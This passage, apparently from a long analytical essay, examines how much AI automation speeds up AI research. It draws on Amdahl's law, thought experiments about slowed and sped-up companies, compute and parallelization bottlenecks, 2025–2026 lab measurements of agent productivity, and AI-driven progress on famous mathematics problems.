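Forethought summarises the answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times, which is below the thirtyfold speed of a single copy. By Amdahl's law, if workers thirty times as fast only double the pace, almost half of the original time must be spent on things they cannot speed up. For a twentyfold speed-up, that share must be under 2%.

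Most of the researchers thought this remaining time would go to running experiments. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra workers would not help enormously. Another could list many things to improve, such as the training data and the model's design, but each improvement would need testing.

Researcher 4's speed-up shrinks over a longer period, as one would expect if the easy improvements run out first, while Researcher 5's grows. One interviewee said a speed-up might grow because abundant AI labour would bring forward a breakthrough as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The interviewee thought such a breakthrough would probably come within three to ten years even without that labour.

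These are guesses by five people from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The guesses also predate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which relied heavily on further training of an existing model. But concern about compute is common. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five.

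The scenario is easier than reality because its computers are free, whereas real AI workers and experiments compete for the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that shifts compute to AI workers in this way has to run fewer experiments or buy more chips.

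### A slowed company and a sped-up one

Few people have a reliable sense of what a thousandfold increase in research labour would do. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, suggest imagining a decrease first. They compare three companies with the same total compute. The last two rows here follow from their figures.

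| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at a leading AI company | Today's mix, after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
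| Total labour, in person-years | 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Chip-years per person-year | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

The time in the table is the time the researchers experience. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI workers work fifty times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. To them, the chips seem to run fifty times as slowly, so the table lists a fiftieth as many chips for them. The factor of fifty includes a factor of three for working round the clock and an allowance for better coordination, so the AI workers think at most about 17 times as fast as people.

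Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big, because thinking time again increases fiftyfold, the researchers again get better, and the staff grows fiftyfold instead of fivefold. Greenblatt therefore expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about twenty times. Chan and colleagues appeal to the same intuition when they write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

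The inference fails if losing labour does more harm than gaining it does good. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for some reasons why it might. Extra staff increasingly get in each other's way, so they cut SlowCorp's staff by only a factor of five. A week may also be too short for people to get started on anything, in which case SlowCorp could have two weeks.

They also discuss a more serious reason, using a farm as an example. With a hundredth of the water, a farm grows much less wheat, but with a hundred times as much water it does not grow much more, because it has no more land. If AI companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, adding much more of only one may likewise help little. Greenblatt doubts this. AI researchers used over ten million times as much compute in 2025 as in 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared, and neither labour nor compute became useless.

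Greenblatt also imagines aliens who think at one-fiftieth of our speed but have equally good computers. They could argue that their research was already near the point where faster thinking would stop helping, but we can see from our own progress that they would be wrong. Anyone who makes the same argument about people needs evidence that our speed happens to be near that point.

The farm is an example of complements, and we can use the earlier formula for analysis and planning to see how much they matter. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight. If θ is zero, cutting labour to a tenth divides research output by 3.2, and increasing labour tenfold multiplies output by the same factor. If θ is −1, cutting labour to a tenth divides output by 5.5, but increasing it tenfold multiplies output by only 1.8. So we can expect a sped-up company to gain as much as a slowed one loses only if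 θ is about zero or higher.

Attempts to measure this have given conflicting answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, compute and labour are substitutes. In another model, which accounts for how large the best AI systems have become, they are complements.

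One commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post noted that if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models, a company with ten million times the compute may be able to run hardly any more of them, because the models have grown too. In that case, the growth in compute since 2012 would not show that research can proceed with any ratio of labour to chips.

Greenblatt replied that AI researchers could choose to improve smaller models. If they aimed for a thousandth of the training compute, they would give up roughly four years' worth of algorithmic progress, but could run far more tests at nearly full size. The commenter found this plausible but asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on systems as weak as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Such systems might have been too weak for the idea to show any sign of working.

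Another commenter argued that SlowCorp is worse off than it should be, because its 800 employees could not complete an ordinary large training run, which takes more than a week. A company that had always had few, slow researchers and plenty of chips would have designed training runs to finish in a day and automated more of its testing. It would still be slower than a real AI company, but the commenter could not guess by how much. This is a good objection because it undermines the tenfold estimate for SlowCorp that the rest of the argument relies on. The objection applies less to AutomatedCorp, whose researchers would have decades of thinking time to adapt.

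A commenter also questioned whether the extra thinking would be worth much. AutomatedCorp's researchers would mainly gain time to think between experiments, and the commenter tentatively expected steeply diminishing returns from planning each experiment for longer. Someone else worried that a thousand research groups might make the same 20 discoveries fifty times, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. The reply was that even with a harsh penalty for duplicated work, fifty times the staff would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, and these workers would also think fifty times as fast.

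### Extra copies and faster thinkers

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give extra copies and faster thinking separate effects in the same scenario of 30 copies at thirty times human speed. They treat progress in AI software, meaning every improvement except more compute, as the product of labour and experiment compute, each raised to a power:

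Speed of progress = (copies<sup>0.6</sup> × thinking speed)<sup>0.5</sup> × compute<sup>0.5</sup>

The power of 0.6 represents duplicated effort among copies, and the power of 0.5 represents the growing shortage of compute as labour increases. Thirty copies at human speed make progress 2.8 times as fast, while one copy at thirty times human speed makes it 5.5 times as fast. Thirty copies at thirty times human speed make it 15 times as fast. With the same total labour, 900 copies at human speed would make progress only 7.7 times as fast, while a single copy at 900 times human speed would make it 30 times as fast.

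These results depend on the two powers, which are rough estimates. Davidson and Houlden also averaged the overall speed-ups from Forethought's interviews and got five. They doubled this to ten for software, because they attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more compute. After considering several other methods, they settled on an initial speed-up between 2 and 32 times, with a central estimate of eight.

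In their formula, adding copies always speeds up research. A trillion times as many researchers would do a year's work in a little over two hours, even with the same chips. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, considers this kind of result implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, they cannot double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them, test them and repeat.

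Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the usual model of technological growth, in which more researchers speed up progress but discoveries get harder to make as technology improves. The ceiling limits the number of researchers counted to those a field can use at one time. It depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. A good simulator of the robot factory would raise the ceiling by letting engineers test many changes at once. Anthropic's tools for coordinating teams of agents also raise it.

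An example with invented figures illustrates the ceiling's effect. Suppose that each time AI software doubles in quality, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work. Suppose also that the first doubling takes three months and that the laboratory already has as many researchers as it can use.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
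|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 75% | 1 week | 11 months |
| 1.6 times | 94% | 7 weeks | 23 months |
| 1.5 times | 100% | 3 months | 30 months |

These rows correspond to the three outcomes Trammell describes. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of researchers, progress accelerates as in the usual model. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to keep progress steady, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising.

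Trammell does not know which case applies to AI research, and writes that hardly anyone has studied the question. He thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than the ceiling. AI researchers may also be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know. But today's copies share the same biases. In his example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

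He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed length of time. This would show when extra agents stop helping. A fixed period matters because research also gets harder as it goes on, and over a long project this would be hard to separate from the effect of crowding.

Although the ceiling limits how many researchers can work at once, a faster researcher can get more done without anyone dividing the work. But an experiment such as a training run is a long series of calculations, many of which depend on earlier results. A laboratory with more chips can do more runs at once, but Trammell argues that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each run.

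Suppose a research programme has ten rounds. In each round, a human researcher thinks for 20 days and then runs a five-day experiment, and the result determines what to do next. No more than ten researchers can usefully share the thinking.

| Researchers | Thinking in each round | Experiment in each round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at human speed | 20 days | 5 days | 250 days |
| Thirty at human speed | 2 days | 5 days | 70 days |
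| One at thirty times human speed | 16 hours | 5 days | 57 days |
| Thirty at thirty times human speed | 1.6 hours | 5 days | 51 days |

Another thousand copies would not change the second or last row. Faster thinking helps in both, but the programme will still take at least 50 days unless the researchers change the experiments.

Some real experiments take much longer than five days. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can last three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training instead of starting again, or by finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Nobody yet knows how much of the delay either approach can avoid.

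### Making experiments go further

Fast researchers could use some of their extra thinking time to get more out of the available chips. Forethought asked its five interviewees how much various improvements would speed up experiments. Their estimates for better sharing of chips and staff mostly apply to whole projects.

| Improvement | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
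|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bugs | 1.3 times | 1.5–2 times | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | 1.05 times |
| Better-designed experiments | 1.15 times | Less than from fixing bugs | 2–4 times | 2–5 times | 1.1–1.15 times |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.05 times | More than from fixing bugs | 10 times | "Massively" faster | 1.15–1.2 times |
| Better sharing of chips and staff | 1.2 times | About the same as fixing bugs | 10–100 times | Very little | 1.05 times |

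Fixing bugs can only recover the time that bugs waste. To double the speed of its experiments this way, a laboratory would have to be losing half of its experiment time to bugs, and for a fivefold gain, four-fifths. Losses that large are hard to believe if a bug is just a coding error, especially in large experiments, because researchers usually find coding errors in smaller trials first. They are easier to believe if bugs also include well-run experiments that turn out to address the wrong question, as one interviewee suggested.

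Better planning could avoid some of those experiments. One interviewee thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a laboratory that picked more of the best ones could gain a lot. AI researchers could read the entire research literature before choosing, watch every experiment as it ran, and stop the hopeless ones early. According to Chan and colleagues, in some situations AI systems are already better than people at predicting which research ideas will work.

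Another interviewee expected little gain, because many people already choose experiments well and noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from past ones. The gain is also limited in principle, because researchers don't need an experiment if they can predict its result. The experiments most worth running are therefore often the ones with results that are hard to predict. More thinking can rule out tests that would teach little, but some ideas will still fail for reasons that only a test can reveal.

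The laboratory would probably gain the most from running smaller experiments. If a test needs a hundredth of the compute, the laboratory can run a hundred of them in place of one. Small experiments currently tie up researchers more than chips, mostly because someone has to write the code, and fast AI workers would remove most of that delay. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews by the *AI 2027* forecasters in which researchers expected to progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, they would still work at about a fifth of their original pace with a thousandth of the compute. But this extrapolates from a guess about a tenfold cut to a far larger cut than anyone had in mind.

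Small experiments are useful only if their results hold for large models, which they sometimes don't. Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Researchers can test an idea at several small sizes and extrapolate, but the trend may not continue at larger sizes. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They add that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that AI could not set off an explosive acceleration through better software alone.

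Some improvements to AI need few large experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees gave as examples better prompts, better software around a model, and fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular job. The interviewee thought fine-tuning was limited more by a shortage of talent than of compute, so automated researchers could produce many more specialised models. Another suggestion was to have large teams of AI workers solve problems and then train the next model on their work.

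These gains do not simply multiply. When Davidson and Houlden combined the interviewees' estimates for the separate improvements, they got an average speed-up of 14 times, but the same people estimated only five times when asked directly for the overall speed-up. Some of the difference may be double counting. For example, if better planning lets researchers skip a pointless experiment, they save no additional time from fixing its bugs.

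Slow experiments also make it easier for people with tools to keep up. In the ten-round programme, an agent with thirty times human speed takes 57 days. Someone with an equally fast tool who spends a day considering each result takes 67 days, about 18% longer. But if smaller tests cut each experiment from five days to half a day, the agent takes 12 days and the person 22, nearly twice as long. Waiting for people therefore delays a laboratory proportionally more as AI researchers get better at working with little compute.

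## What AI laboratories measured in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Forethought's interviewees were guessing about AI colleagues that did not exist yet. By late 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies gave agents much of their daily work, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had reported figures on the results. These figures cover four different measures, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. AI writes most of the code and finishes about half of one class of tasks without help. Estimates of how much faster it makes researchers range from 1.5 to 12 times. Research as a whole has either doubled its pace or not sped up noticeably, depending on the estimate.

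| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Lines of code, or changes to code | Whether the code was worth having, and how long people spent checking it |
| Share of tasks finished unaided | Tasks an agent completes with nobody stepping in | Who chose the tasks, and what it costs to repair the failures |
| Speed-up of individual researchers | How much faster people work with AI than without it | Waiting for chips and for other people |
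| Speed-up of research progress | How fast new models improve, compared with an earlier period | Whether AI is the cause |

An agent could do well on any of these measures without having an advantage over a person who uses the same AI. A rise in the last two usually means that people with tools have improved.

### Code, and the people who check it

AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Developers review all the AI-written code. Agents and developers together finished one complicated code migration six times as fast as Google could have a year earlier.

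In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its research, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, which suggests that writing code was not the main thing holding research back. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

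Only about one change in eight was completed without a hand-off. DeepMind's human engineers used tools, but these had not visibly sped up the overall process.

The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. His remark and the steady rise of the index in the October report could both be true if discoveries were getting harder and AI made up for it, or if the situation changed within weeks. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, so I would not set the October result aside because of it.

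Even a large increase in code is a poor guide to how much research has increased. Lines of code per contributor at OpenAI rose about eightfold, according to the LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, who doubts that productivity rose in proportion. If code and all other research work have equal weight and the amount of other work stays the same, the formula for complements and substitutes gives 2.8 times the research for eight times the code when θ is zero, and 1.8 times when θ is −1. If the two are perfect complements, research does not increase at all. These figures also assume that the new lines are as useful as the old ones, which is doubtful when AI writes longer code and people ask for things they would not have bothered to write by hand.

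In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents' code often worked as intended, but developers could not easily use it as it was because of inadequate tests, poor formatting or low general quality. Automatic scoring misses such faults, and a person has to fix them.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, suggested in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that companies publish a better statistic, the share of code changes that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. If people have to do the managing, approving and reviewing, she said, "things can only go so fast". The share would come close to measuring how much work AI does without handing it off to people.

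### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI has measured hand-offs more directly, by estimating how many research tasks its agents complete without any help. In October 2026 they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Results varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models for users. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

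A project made of such tasks is much harder than any one of them. If ten tasks must follow one another and each has an independent 46% chance of success, an agent completes all ten unaided about once in 2,400 attempts. At 79%, it would do so about once in 11 attempts. Small gains on single tasks therefore raise the chance of completing a long chain by a much larger factor. When the success rate on each task doubled between March and October, the chance of completing ten in a row rose by a factor of 1,024, though it remained tiny.

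People rescue these chains by intervening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published two months earlier, reported that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day, and a growing number ran four or more agents at once. The agents were working in parallel under human direction. OpenAI also found that their output had grown since January in every type of work, markedly in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

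That division of labour resembles Grace's picture of large tasks, in which a person makes the few big decisions and a tool does the rest, but the researchers also make many small corrections. In many cases the agent would not have finished without those corrections, so OpenAI's figures do not show that it could have finished sooner without them.

METR's time horizons point to much longer stretches of independent work. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had used an older set of tasks to calculate a doubling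 time of about 196 days, or six and a half months, for the whole period since 2019.

Agents manage half of METR's 27-hour tasks, while OpenAI's managed slightly less than half of 3-hour tasks, probably because the tasks are different. METR needs tasks with a clear goal and a definite way to score the result. A researcher's real request may depend on unwritten knowledge of the project, and a correct answer may still not suit the next step of the work. OpenAI's number is the better guide to how often a researcher has to get involved, while METR's better shows what agents can do when someone has specified the work well.

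A time horizon also doesn't measure speed. A 27-hour task takes a person 27 hours, but the model may need one hour or 50. A longer horizon reduces the number of hand-offs. Suppose that in the same 2,000-hour project, an agent is equally likely to go wrong at any point. With a one-hour horizon, a person who wants at most a 20% risk of an error between checks has to check after every 19 minutes' worth of human work, or about 6,200 times. With a 27-hour horizon, they have to check after about every nine hours' worth, or about 230 times. At 15 minutes per check, the time spent checking falls from 1,550 hours to 58.

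An agent with a 27-hour horizon would have practically no chance of finishing the 2,000-hour project alone, so for now the project is possible only because a person using the tools checks the work. That would change as the horizon approached 2,000 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, this would take just under two years, provided that the trend for checkable tasks continued and also held for research that is hard to score.

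Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. To show that an agent beats a person with tools, a study would have to let the people use those same models.

### Choosing experiments well

The most serious objection to fast AI research is that a faster researcher still waits just as long for chips to run each experiment. An agent can partly make up for this by learning more from each hour of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested that ability in *TasteVal* (October 2026), which covers eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, but the same coding agent runs them for every model, so that programming skill doesn't decide the result.

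Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for comparison and used the best attempt on each task. This is a demanding standard, because no single expert is likely to match the best attempts across all eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as those best attempts. AI models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If we trace that trend back, in December models were about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts, and they overtook them around the end of June.

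An agent that uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently still needs experiments, and how much it gains depends on how it saves the compute. At thirty times human speed, a researcher takes 57 days to complete the imagined programme of ten rounds, each with a five-day experiment. If better choices reduce the number of rounds, the agent could finish in about 25 days. If they instead reduce the number of experiments run side by side in each round, the programme still takes 57 days, but the same chips can support more than two such programmes at once. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, where compute has an exponent of 0.5, 2.3 times as much compute makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast.

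Eight tasks is a small sample, and a good score on them may not carry over to the largest experiments at an AI company. METR noted in July 2026 that problems in AI research benchmarks often do not resemble work at the frontier, and that most such benchmarks either have no human results for comparison or have them only for a day's or a week's work. *TasteVal* includes a human comparison, which is one reason to give it weight.

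Choosing experiments is only one part of a research project. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses a 2026 paper in which frontier agents performed poorly on an open-ended research problem. It concludes that this is an unresolved bottleneck, which may or may not have to be solved before AI research can be fully automated. This result does not conflict with the one on choosing experiments, because an agent could choose experiments very well and still lose its way over a whole project.

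Of these results, *TasteVal* comes closest to showing an agent beating people at the slow, thoughtful part of science, but it concerns judgement rather than speed. An expert could ask Opus 5.5 which experiments to run, follow the advice and save as much compute as the agent would. The agent would have a large advantage only if experts often rejected good advice, or if they took a long time to consider it compared with the time needed to run the experiments.

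### Were Anthropic's staff four times as productive?

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them have been unreliable. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

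The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown has no bearing on the speed of research in late 2026. The more interesting result is that the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. They thought the tools made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84.

METR tried to repeat this kind of trial, but better AI made it harder to run. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, developers kept some tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up, and such tasks are the ones that would show the largest gains. Many developers also had agents working on several tasks at once, so the time from start to finish of one task no longer showed how much effort it had taken. METR began to change the design and to look at other methods, including automatic analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

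Surveys are cheaper, and AI companies can survey their staff about models that nobody outside has used. The productivity uplift reported by Anthropic's staff has grown quickly. Commenters on wunan's shortform discuss an early system card (a document in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks) that gave a median uplift of two times among heavy users and a mean of more than three times. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, gave an uplift of four times. By November, staff were informally reporting about twelve times.

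In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt disputed the fourfold productivity figure, mainly because nobody outside Anthropic could tell what it meant. It could mean at least four things.

| Meaning of "four times as productive" | What it would be equivalent to |
|---|---|
| Serial labour | Everyone does everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings, but without AI |
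| Parallel labour | The company has four times as many similar staff, but no AI |
| Current work | Last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI |
| Share of work | AI does three-quarters of the work |

Speeding up serial labour fourfold is worth far more than having four times the staff, for the same reason that fifty copies could not shorten the ten dependent steps. The figure for current work can be large while the benefit is small. Suppose that in a 40-hour week a researcher and several agents produce work that would once have taken 160 hours, but 100 of those hours went into extra charts and tests that nobody would have done by hand. If these are worth a tenth as much per hour as the rest, the week's output is worth 70 hours of the old work. The researcher is 1.75 times as productive, but could honestly answer "four times" if the question were carelessly worded. One reader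 of Redwood Research's post called both this measure and the share of work relatively useless, because AI changes what work a company does.

Even a careful person may overlook the tasks that now take up most of their time. If someone used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours planning experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues, AI might cut the coding to two hours. Asked how much AI helps, that person is likely to think of the coding, which is now ten times as fast. But the same work still takes 22 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.8, and most of those hours go to tasks the person doesn't associate with AI. This mistake is easiest to make just after a new model arrives, before people have run into their next bottleneck. Similarly, if everyone in a company prepares experiments four times as fast but then waits in the same queue for chips, each person can truthfully report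 a large gain while the company hardly moves faster.

Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess was that AI had sped up serial labour at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.55. To estimate the effect on AI progress, Greenblatt raises the staff speed-up to the power of 0.55, because experiments also need compute. In this estimate, two-thirds of progress comes from this research and one-third from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. A fourfold speed-up of the staff therefore makes research 2.1 times as fast and AI progress about 1.8 times as fast. Powers of 0.3 and 0.7, which Greenblatt also considers somewhat plausible, change the result a good deal.

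| Power for labour | AI progress if staff are 1.55 times as fast | AI progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 1.2 times | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

Anthropic had written that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about forty times, roughly ten times what it had observed. Even in the most pessimistic row of the table, half that uplift is enough. Either Anthropic assumed that compute matters much more, or its "four times" was not a speed-up of serial labour. I find the second explanation easier to believe, and Greenblatt also allows that the survey may mostly have captured respondents' general impressions.

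METR criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for similar reasons in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. It wrote that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The same month, METR still recommended that AI companies run careful surveys, because these can address questions that experiments cannot. It acknowledged, however, that it is difficult to determine how exaggerated the results are.

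### Twice the pace, with most of the evidence hidden

Instead of asking its staff, a company can measure how fast its models improve. From August to October 2026, METR employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR's employees found informative.

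The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) give the details.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
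| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could have argued for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

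Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI labour. Epoch AI found acceleration across the industry on three of its four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which were a new idea rather than a result of automation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. METR's reasons for the 80% estimate are redacted, so outsiders cannot check them.

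In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not take part in the assessment, works out what a doubling would imply for the researchers. Training compute contributes to progress and has not sped up, so software improvements must be arriving two to three times as fast. If these depend equally on experiments and labour, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra arrives at roughly ten times, close to the twelve that staff report. She compares this to researchers living in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

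The agreement between ten and twelve offers limited reassurance, because small changes to the inputs change the first number a lot. If we use Greenblatt's formula and credit AI with 80% of the acceleration, a pace of 1.9 times requires researchers to be 3.8 times as fast, while a pace of 1.4 times requires them to be only twice as fast. The published evidence is therefore compatible with anything from about two to ten.

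Grendel1209 also saw OpenAI's figures as a reason to doubt that AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, since a competitor with models nearly as good should have sped up similarly. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI about tenfold since July and were producing far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The objection has some force, because the number of experiments would level off if chips were the bottleneck, and OpenAI itself had warned in September that compute might become more important as other limits eased. But researchers can also learn faster without running more experiments if they choose better ones, an ability that *TasteVal* measures, and the number of experiments cannot distinguish this from a shortage of chips.

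If the doubling at Anthropic is real, it still came from people using AI tools. The comparison is between researchers who direct agents in 2026 and researchers who had weaker AI before, so an independent agent now has to beat a higher standard, as Grace predicted. The standard rose because researchers handed over more of their work, which also brings them closer to the limit Gwern described, where an even faster tool hardly helps.

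## Mathematics in 2026, where research is mostly thinking

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether fast thinking helps in slow, important work, because it requires no quick reactions and the work is mostly thinking. AI researchers usually have to wait for chips to test a new idea, while mathematicians need no laboratory. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers occur. He had built the proof with Claude over about 41 days.

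Computers can also check much of the work. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Lean version of Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, and the checking tool's maintainers certified it the day after its release, according to *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026).

People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove, but this is usually a small job. In October, OpenAI released a 199-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that its formal statement is only nine lines long. In Liang's model, people need more effort to check a larger result, but that is hardly the case here.

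### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted the solutions among the top 100. Thirty-two of these problems fell in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four, and at least seventy times the average rate of those years.

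An older estimate of the normal pace is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* put the half-life of notable conjectures at about 100 years, with a warning that biases probably distort the figure. At that rate, mathematicians would solve one in 100 open problems about every year and a half.

Ranking problems by mentions favours famous ones, which AI companies also like to work on, so 32% is too high for mathematics in general. OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to the model behind its October release and reported results on 372 of them, or 9%. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

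AI's success would be less surprising if most of these results were counterexamples, because a single case can refute a conjecture about all numbers, and a fast machine can try many cases. In August, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers remarked that the most notable results from language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples (quoted in mjtsai, 2026, *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem*).

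The later figures do not support this explanation. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Most of the others are general arguments that cover infinitely many cases, which nobody can produce by trying cases one by one.

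### The Unique Games Conjecture

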